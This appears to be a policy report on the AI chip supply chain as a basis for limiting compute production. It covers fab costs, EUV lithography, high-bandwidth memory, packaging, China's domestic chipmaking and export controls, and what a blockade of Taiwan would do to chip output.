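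If someone built the same module to escape a limit and ran it at a tenth of its capacity, the capital cost would rise to $250,000 a wafer. That is still only $4,000 per H100-equivalent, or 8% of the cost of the data centre, though poor yields could double or triple it. A commercial foundry would go bankrupt with such a fab, but a government or a very rich company that badly wanted AI chips could pay for it.

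Because leading-edge fabs need such large scale, hundreds of small workshops are very unlikely to replace TSMC. One or two large fabs could still be built in countries outside an agreement, and two or three full modules could supply all the AI processors the world needed in 2026. Producers could also use older processes, since the 2017 estimate for a 5 nm fab was only about half the price of a 2 nm module today. Limited access to machines and to people who know how to run the process would hold these producers back, even if they had enough money, because both take time to acquire.

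### Who pays for new fabs

Moore suspected in 1995 that finance would come to determine how fast the industry progressed, since costs were rising much faster than revenue. One answer, from Ross's article as quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, is that the price of a fab matters less than the value of what it makes. Even a $100 billion fab would be economical if it made transistors cheaply enough to undercut a $10 billion competitor.

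That defence has weakened because transistors have stopped getting much cheaper. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* shows the cost per transistor levelling off from about 2012. But buyers of AI chips will pay for speed and energy efficiency even if transistors cost the same as before. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so it kept about two-thirds of its revenue after direct production costs, including depreciation.

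TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion on capital in 2026, according to Observer. That would pay for about two 2 nm modules, although some of the money will go to packaging and other things. Based on its results and fourth-quarter forecast, TSMC's revenue for the year will be roughly $175 billion, which puts capital spending at a little over a third of revenue. Its usual range is 30–50%, according to Conversable Economist. Observer reports that the company is building at an "unprecedented pace", but this isn't straining its finances by its own past standards. Capital spending from 2026 to 2028 should be substantially higher than in the previous three years.

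SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, projects that industry-wide spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs will rise from $133 billion in 2026 to $151 billion in 2027, according to Quartz.

Government subsidies reduce what fab owners pay. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training, plus a 25% tax credit for investment. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, companies announced $166 billion of projects within a year, though many depended on federal aid. The credit is now 35%. If all of a $30 billion module qualified, the credit would cut its capital cost per wafer from $25,000 to about $16,000. The module could then run at 65% of capacity with the same capital cost per wafer as an unsubsidized one at full capacity.

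It is hard to tell how many fabs exist only because of subsidies. TSMC calls the school-tax break it wants in Texas "determinative", and the state comptroller's office agrees, although the office has not audited the company's projections. The break is worth $354 million, or 1.6% of the investment. That might decide which of two sites TSMC chooses, but it is very unlikely to decide whether TSMC builds another fab. With AI demand this strong, subsidies probably affect where fabs go more than how many there are. They would have more effect on the number of fabs in a slump or under a cap, when a government might pay for a fab that no investor would fund.

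### Could cost act as a cap?

Cost limits who can build a leading-edge fab much more than it limits how many chips the world makes. The three remaining companies can raise the money, and they don't need very much of it for AI processors. The two or three modules required would cost $50–105 billion at 2 nm prices, or between one and two years of TSMC's current capital spending.

Cost could become a real limit if AI revenue collapsed and governments didn't make up the shortfall. Chipmakers would probably first cancel or delay fabs for the next process generation, but keep running existing fabs because they had already paid for them. This would be more like a technology freeze than a production cap, and it would last only until demand recovered or a government paid for new fabs.

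## The machines, memory and packaging that fabs depend on

A leading-edge fab needs EUV lithography machines from ASML, and AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Governments could affect fabs everywhere, including in Taiwan, by restricting any of these inputs. The effects would differ a lot, because an EUV machine lasts for decades and prints phone chips as well as AI chips, whereas a stack of high-bandwidth memory usually goes into an AI chip within months.

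### How an EUV machine prints a chip

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which still print most layers of a chip, use wavelengths of 193 nm or longer, while EUV machines use 13.5 nm. Without EUV, a chipmaker has to split each of the finest layers across several masks and exposures, which costs more and causes more defects.

The machine makes its light from tin. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes a generator that shoots out molten droplets about 25 microns wide at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger pulse turns the pancake into a plasma that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light, while flowing gas carries away tin debris that would otherwise ruin the mirror.

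Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light's path close to a vacuum. Each mirror has 40–50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers and reflects at most about 70% of the light. Four mirrors direct the beam onto the mask and six more project the pattern onto the wafer, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024). If each mirror reflects 65% of the light, about 1.3% (0.65¹⁰) remains after all ten, as *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) calculates, so the source has to be very powerful.

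The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern on its surface. The machine scans light across the mask while moving the wafer in step. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so a 20 nm feature on the wafer is 80 nm wide on the mask. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next patch. Once it has covered the wafer, the wafer goes to other machines and later returns for another layer.

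### Why only ASML makes them

Each EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to ship, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to Congress on export controls. If one of the machine's mirrors were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Two German companies supply the hardest parts, with Zeiss making the optics and Trumpf the laser. A competitor would need substitutes for both, then years of practice in making the whole machine run reliably.

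A rival to ASML would also be entering a small market. ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025, while spending €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China will need 10–15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. Chinese engineers have built a prototype, but it is far from being able to run day and night in a fab.

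ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and is considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. Even so, it now expects demand to exceed supply in both years, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030.

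In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each. Its newer "High-NA" machines, which print finer features, cost more than €400 million each, according to Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*. TSMC doesn't plan to use them until 2030 or 2031, so a technology freeze that banned only High-NA machines would barely affect TSMC before then.

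### How many machines a fab needs

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates how many wafers one EUV machine can support, assuming 160 exposures an hour, 84% uptime and 20 EUV exposures per wafer. ASML now rates its main model at 220 wafers an hour. With that speed,

220 × 8,760 hours × 0.84 ÷ 20 ≈ 81,000 wafers a year,

or about 6,700 a month. A module with 20,000 wafer starts a month would then need three machines.

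This is almost certainly too few. Kandek (2026), citing figures from Patel, reports that one gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 2 million exposures and 3.5 machines. That works out at 570,000 exposures per machine per year, about a third of what a machine would do at its rated speed. The rate is probably lower because many layers need more light than the rating assumes, and because machines wait for the rest of the fab. At this rate, the module needs eight or nine machines, and 100,000 wafer starts a month need about 42. Nine machines cost roughly €2.2 billion, less than a tenth of the estimated price of the module.

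If AI processors took 44,000 wafers a month in 2026, as estimated earlier, they used the equivalent of about 18 EUV machines. Ordinary memory chips (DRAM) also need EUV, with about five exposures per wafer in 2025, rising to 7–10 by 2030, according to *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024). Kandek's estimate for one gigawatt includes 170,000 memory wafers, which at five exposures each account for over 40% of the gigawatt's total EUV exposures. Including memory, AI chips would have needed about 30 machines, a tenth of the roughly 300 in use. Even if the true number is double, about 80% of the world's EUV machines were making other chips.

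### How long they run without ASML

Unnamed people quoted by Taipei Times (2024) said EUV machines need such frequent maintenance that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML has about 10,000 customer-support staff, and TRUMPF trains them to do over 95% of the service work on its lasers. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves but still need ASML's parts.

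Different parts of an EUV scanner wear out at different rates. The collector mirror typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Nobody has published a test of how long a whole machine would last without support.

China's DUV machines provide only weak evidence about what happens when servicing ends. Evertiq (2024) reported that they would stop working from 2025 if the Dutch government ended servicing. But McGuire testified in November 2025 that allied firms were still maintaining equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, so the prediction had not been tested. He thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes a more gradual loss of yield and efficiency, which fabs might delay by stockpiling parts.

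A reasonable guess is that a fab with EUV machines would lose much of its output within months of an unexpected cut-off. With a year's warning, its owner could stockpile parts and strip some machines to repair others, and might keep a shrinking number running for another year or two.

### High-bandwidth memory

The three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The largest has about 57% of the market, according to Akimitsu's study of how concentrated AI's supply chain is (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Making this memory requires an advanced DRAM process, a way to connect a stack of very thin chips vertically, and yields high enough that bad layers don't ruin too many stacks. A new supplier would probably need several years to do this, though Chinese memory makers have already started.

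The 33 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026 equal about 13 million B200s in computing power. Each B200 has eight memory stacks, so 13 million B200s would require over 100 million stacks. Other AI chips carry different amounts of memory, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

Memory makers responded to the shortage of late 2025 by ordering €7.4 billion of lithography equipment in one quarter, more than processor makers did, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Chips made on a new machine reach shops over a year after the machine is delivered, so much of the equipment arriving in 2026 won't add to supply until late 2027 or later.

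AI's demand for memory also affects other buyers. High-bandwidth memory takes three or four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to a forum post on SemiWiki. Kandek reports that high-end phones are getting more expensive and manufacturers are making fewer cheap phones as chipmakers shift capacity to AI.

### Advanced packaging

Akimitsu estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS process at a comparable scale or yield.

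If one packaging wafer holds about 15 B200-sized packages, packaging 13 million B200s in 2026 would take roughly 70,000 wafers a month. This figure does not come from TSMC.

Packaging would be easier to replace than EUV lithography because its wiring is much coarser. ASML sells a packaging machine, the XT:260, that uses i-line light, an older type of ultraviolet with a longer wavelength. Intel and Samsung already have packaging processes. A well-funded competitor could perhaps build a large plant in two or three years, but reaching TSMC's yields might take longer.

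### Other equipment and materials

Like lithography, other chipmaking steps depend on a few companies. Five toolmakers have 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to McGuire: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The American companies are strongest in machines that deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the results. ASML and Tokyo Electron also rely on American components, which gives the United States influence over machines made abroad. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Hoya supply light-sensitive coatings and blank masks for EUV.

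China's strength is in raw materials. Akimitsu's concentration index, on which 10,000 means a single supplier, is about 9,800 for gallium production and 8,100 for rare-earth processing, which implies Chinese shares of around 99% and 90%. Chipmaking machines use rare earths in magnets and lasers, while gallium goes into power electronics and optical components.

In October 2025, ASML was preparing for disruption from new Chinese limits on rare earths, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Investor.bg's *Поръчките на ASML надминаха очакванията, докато AI надпреварата подкрепя търсенето* (2025). Akimitsu points out that China's position comes from its refineries, not its geology. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, but until they did, China could hurt chipmakers by cutting off supplies.

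These materials would be a poor basis for a cap because they are produced by the tonne, factories use them in many other products, and each AI chip contains only a tiny amount. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists silicon wafers among the things governments could restrict, but every kind of chip needs them.

### Which inputs are best to limit

The table ranks the inputs as places to limit AI chips specifically. The replacement times are rough estimates for a well-funded newcomer.

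| Input | Main suppliers | Time to replace | Counting units | Harm to other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High-bandwidth memory | 3 | 3–6 years | easy: stacks and their capacity | small |
| 2. Advanced packaging | 1, with about 90% | 2–4 years | easy: finished packages | small to moderate |
| 3. New EUV machines | 1 | 10 years or more | very easy: under 100 a year | large, but delayed |
| 4. EUV parts and service | 1 | several years | hard | very large |
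| 5. Other chipmaking machines | about 5 | 5–10 years | hard: thousands of machines | large |
| 6. Gallium and rare earths | mostly Chinese refiners | 2–5 years | very hard | very large |

Memory ranks slightly ahead of packaging as a place to set a limit, mainly because a newcomer could replace packaging suppliers sooner. Packaging does have fewer suppliers, and a count of packages is nearly a count of finished AI chips. Governments could also limit both and compare the number of memory stacks sold with the number that packaging plants use.

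*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests first monitoring memory, processor production and packaging, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. It predicts little effect on other products, which is plausible for memory and packaging. A limit on high-bandwidth memory could even help phone and PC makers, because each bit not made would free enough wafer area for three or four bits of ordinary DRAM.

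EUV machines would be the best thing to restrict if the aim were to cap capacity for all advanced chips. They are so large, expensive and few that selling one secretly would be difficult, and no company other than ASML could supply them. But restricting them would affect the supply of AI chips only slowly.

If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines in January 2027, the world would still have about 350 of them at the end of 2028, compared with about 545 under ASML's plans. Chip output in 2027 would hardly change, because new machines take over a year to affect supply. The existing machines would also keep working, since about 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

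Upgrades would further weaken a limit on the number of machines. The current EUV model is 37% faster than an earlier one, and ASML has upgraded machines already in fabs to the same speed. Besides counting machines, governments would therefore have to restrict upgrades or count exposures. Even then, AI companies could outbid most phone makers for the available capacity, so phones and PCs might become scarce well before AI chips did.

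A limit on packaging would reduce the supply of chips much sooner, because packaging is the last step of chipmaking. If TSMC halved its output of AI packages, shipments of finished chips would fall within weeks. A limit on high-bandwidth memory might take a few months to reduce shipments, depending on how much memory Nvidia and other buyers had in stock.

The limit would have to cut quantities directly. Akimitsu points out that upstream inputs are a small part of the final cost, so a tax on packaging or memory would have to be enormous before AI companies bought noticeably fewer chips.

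Chip designers would also look for ways around a memory limit. They could use ordinary DRAM, or put more memory on the processor itself, and accept worse performance on many tasks. A rule that defined AI chips only by their high-bandwidth memory would miss these designs, so it would also need a threshold for computing power.

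## How far China can make its own AI chips

China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes chips that fall between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm generations without EUV machines. It supplies Huawei, the telecoms company whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. A cap on TSMC and its suppliers would not limit this production, so its size and likely growth matter.

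### Printing fine lines with older machines

SMIC relies on immersion DUV machines, mostly ASML's, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The finest spacing a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather:

smallest spacing = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

For immersion DUV this gives 193 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 71 nm, and for today's standard EUV machines 13.5 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 20 nm. Real fabs stay somewhat above both limits. In a 7 nm-class process the tightest wires are about 40 nm apart from centre to centre, so EUV can print them in one exposure but DUV can't.

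Chipmakers can print finer patterns without EUV by using multiple patterning. The simplest method splits a layer between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The two patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres. Another method starts with lines 80 nm apart. The fab deposits a thin film on both sides of each line and then removes the line, which leaves two thin lines in its place, 40 nm apart. Further masks cut these lines into useful shapes. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with multiple patterning in 2018, before it brought in EUV.

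The errors from the extra passes add up. If ten layers need three exposures each instead of one, and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips, the share that survives falls from 90% to 74%. The process is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

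Large chips suffer most, because they are more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws fall at random, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−flaws per cm² × die area in cm²).

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. A smaller die is less likely to contain a flaw. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 51% of the 910C's dies would work, but with 0.3 only 14% would, or about 11 per wafer. At that higher rate, 30% of the 950's dies would work, or about 43 per wafer. SMIC doesn't publish its flaw rate, so these rates and yields are only illustrative.

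SMIC's current N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20% and TSMC to keep a twofold lead until at least 2030.

### How many AI chips China makes

Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) reports a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China and adds two scenarios of its own for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates four times the Commerce Department's number.

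| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (June 2025) | 200,000 | none given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (910Cs, Chinese memory only) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a Chinese chip. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or obtained through intermediaries. The higher figures include these chips, but an official who counted only chips with Chinese-made dies could have reached a much lower number.

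Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. Those chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, the share is at most 6%. McGuire's high case also gives 4% for 2026, so the dispute over chip numbers makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia.

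ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for 78% of that, and the rest came from firms such as Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. If Huawei's share stays the same, Chinese designers will supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or between 3% and 4% of the roughly 33 million projected for the world.

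### How good the chips are

Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. On that measure it is slower than the 910C, which runs at 0.77 times the H100's speed by ChinaTalk's figures. In 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running trained models, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950.

Chinese chips probably perform worse in use than on paper, because Nvidia's software is more mature. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C achieves 60% of an H100's performance.

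Epoch AI found a smaller gap per dollar, about 3.4 times, assuming that the 950DT, the better version of the 950, would cost $20,000. That price now looks too low, since Huawei has raised the list price to more than $37,000, according to Reuters reporting relayed by CNews in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026). At the new price, the gap per dollar is over six times, nearly as large as the gap per chip.

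Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's comparable rack. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports plans for clusters of up to 100,000. This helps a customer who has enough chips and electricity, but it doesn't increase the total computing power that China produces.

Huawei has also moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and promises to double computing power with each generation. SMIC's process will hardly improve in that time, so most of the gain must come from putting more silicon in each package. From 2030, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It claims this will give its chips the transistor density of a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает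 передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A technology freeze defined by transistors per square millimetre would therefore have to state whether stacked layers count separately.

### Memory limits output more than processors do

SMIC could make many more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafer starts a month at 7 nm and better in 2026. If each wafer yields 43 good dies, as in the example above, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 5,800 wafers a month, a tenth of that capacity. The full capacity could produce about 15 million chips a year, or nearly 8 million H100-equivalents.

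That capacity figure is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. This implies a starting point of 20,000, while Patel and colleagues put capacity at 45,000 at the end of 2025. Either would be enough to make all the Ascend chips that Huawei can currently supply with memory.

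The main Chinese memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), produces ordinary DRAM in large quantities but very little high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues estimated its capacity at over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, and thought it could make tens of millions of stacks of high-bandwidth memory a year with less than half of that. But it lacked the equipment to convert its lines, including tools that cut vertical connections through the memory dies, and they expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. They see memory as the bottleneck for China's AI chips, and China's requests in trade talks in 2025 support that view. It asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

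Their forecast of 250,000–300,000 Ascends for 2026 did not account for the 950PR, a version of Huawei's 950 that probably uses memory similar to the low-power DRAM in phones. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the prompt. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less traffic to and from memory. Epoch AI's total for 2026 includes 750,000 of these chips, half of all Ascends, and a limit on high-bandwidth memory alone would not cover them.

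In Epoch AI's breakdown, about 370,000 H100-equivalents of this output come from chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. The other 500,000 or so come from the 950PRs and from 240,000 950DTs that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That number of 950DTs may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of its own.

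Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory over Chinese domestic supply will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives about 99, so an Ascend line using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

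### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The report, which Daily Sabah republished in full as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's machines and finished the prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip.

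The prototype's largest gap was in its optics, because researchers had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. It was also far from purely Chinese, since it used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

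Even if the first chips came in 2030, volume production would come later. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and says its customers' first commercial chips followed in 2019. China should need less time because it knows the design works and has hired people who built it. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

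Little news about the Shenzhen machine has come out since. In July 2026 a Reuters report carried by Euronext still put it years from production, and in August *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described it as a prototype that had made no chips. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date.

A separate company, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai in autumn 2026 but didn't switch it on. The company claims the source produces more than 15 watts and has run continuously for over 100 hours, and expects to need three to five years to commercialise it. ASML introduced 250-watt sources in 2018 and 2019. If throughput rose in proportion to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would print about a seventeenth as many wafers as one with a 250-watt source. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao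 seems to have measured the light where the plasma emits it, before the mirrors absorb some of it, as The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* explains.

South Korean experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He adds that China announced a DUV machine years ago, but he has yet to hear of a fab using it in mass production.

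China has since made slow progress on DUV machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai has started making immersion machines and plans to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML ships about 130 a year. The Chinese machines need more testing, and bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that some critical parts still come from Japan.

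It seems reasonable to guess that a Chinese EUV machine will produce its first chips around 2030 and useful volumes in the mid-2030s. Problems with the optics could easily delay both. Both could come somewhat earlier if China accepted very slow and unreliable machines, and a government could afford the extra expense for AI chips.

### Do export controls slow China or speed it up?

McGuire, who opposes loosening the controls, argues that China is falling further behind. He estimated that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's more recent figure for 2027 is almost the same. McGuire and Epoch AI also agree that Huawei's output is growing more slowly than Nvidia's. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, Huawei's 2025 production was about 550,000 H100-equivalents, so 880,000 in 2026 would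 be 60% more, while the computing power of the world's yearly chip output has been growing about 150% a year.

The opposing case is that controls have given Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain and the customers to pay for it. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive says his company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, in the Indian Express, credits the controls with helping Huawei emerge as a supplier. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model for optimisation. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites new DRAM from CXMT and Huawei's accelerated schedule as signs of progress despite tighter restrictions. ASML's finance chief has warned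 that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would tighten the rules on DUV machines and their servicing, would push China to build its own machines. ASML has a financial interest in the matter, as China provided about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines and memory limits what Huawei can make for them. In 2026 supply is clearly the tighter constraint, since prices for Chinese AI chips rose 20–50% in two months as memory ran short. Extra demand cannot add many chips this year, though the profits from it can pay for fabs later.

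The best evidence of the restrictions' effect so far comes from people inside the Chinese effort. Reuters' sources on China's EUV project, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate their impact, said the restrictions had slowed the country's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and held back Huawei's production of advanced chips. Patel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from supply-chain evidence. They estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 with enough memory.

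The controls' long-run effect is harder to judge, because nobody knows what China would have done without them. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, well before the main restrictions. Its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad began in 2019, a year after Washington started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales, so that pressure may or may not have prompted it. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) says it is unclear whether the controls bought time or hastened independence. They have probably done some of both, by reducing China's output in the 2020s and making a complete Chinese supply chain more likely in the 2030s.

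### What this means for a cap

For the next few years, limiting TSMC, the three big memory makers and ASML would limit nearly all new AI computing power. China's own output would be small, but a cap on production elsewhere would make it a much larger share of the world's new supply. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it would reach about 144 million in 2028, and Chinese output equal to 1% of that would be 1.4 million. If a cap instead held production outside China at 13 million a year, the same 1.4 million would be about 10% of the world's new supply. If production outside China stopped, it would be all of it. Ascend chips without high-bandwidth memory would add to China's total.

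China's AI chip output could also grow much faster than this if CXMT solved its problems with high-bandwidth memory, because SMIC already has spare capacity to make processors. China's progress in memory is therefore more important to watch in the late 2020s than its progress in EUV.

A compute cap would have to include China from the start. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham) examines that claim. If each accelerator had half the computing power of an H100, the cluster could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days on the assumptions used earlier, or 80 times a limit of 10²⁴. A technology freeze at 3 nm, by contrast, would not affect China's fabs until they had EUV or a good substitute.

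Other governments can still limit Chinese production to some extent, because SMIC uses foreign DUV machines that need foreign parts and service. Their ability to do so shrinks with each machine China can build and maintain itself. Once China no longer depends on foreign equipment, only its government could limit how many wafers SMIC starts or how much memory CXMT makes, so a cap on world production would need its consent.

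China could reach that point with machines much less productive than ASML's. Printing the EUV layers for all the world's AI processors in 2026 took the equivalent of about 18 ASML machines running at their usual rate. About 180 Chinese machines, each a tenth as productive, could do the same work, and a government willing to pay for them could build them over several years.

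## What a conflict over Taiwan would do to AI progress

A conflict over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, even without an agreement to limit production. How much this slowed AI would depend mainly on how long deliveries stopped and whether the fabs survived. A blockade that ended within months might delay the growth of AI computing by about half a year, while the destruction of the fabs could delay it by several years.

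Estimates of the chance of war differ a lot. Bloomberg Economics considers both an invasion and a total blockade unlikely for now, and thinks tension will most likely rise gradually over the next five years (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. The post's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

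### A blockade

China could order all ships bound for Taiwan to stop at Chinese ports for inspection, calling this a quarantine and presenting it as customs enforcement in its own territory. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. Shipping companies might see little difference between the two and would probably avoid Taiwan in either case.

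Taiwan's greatest weakness is fuel. It imported 95% of its energy in 2025 and got nearly 48% of its electricity from natural gas, but it had only 11 days of gas in reserve, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience* (2026).

Cancian and colleagues ran 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan for CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Lights Out?*, 2025). Players chose their moves week by week, and models calculated how many merchant ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate. Natural gas ran out in about 10 days in every scenario. Without new supplies, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks. If no ships got through, electricity production would fall to 20% of normal by the ninth week, which CSIS considers enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level, according to Defense News'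 *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity. If the island's power generation halved, TSMC would need almost a fifth of what was left, and if generation fell to 20% of normal, it would need almost half. The government could keep the fabs running for some weeks by cutting off other users, but it would soon face painful choices. Fox News reported that an exercise by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, found that an energy quarantine could halve power generation within weeks and force leaders to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers.

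Fabs also need imported chemicals, gases and spare parts. In April 2026 Taiwan had no strategic helium reserve, though chipmakers had their own stocks, according to VnEconomy's *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG*.

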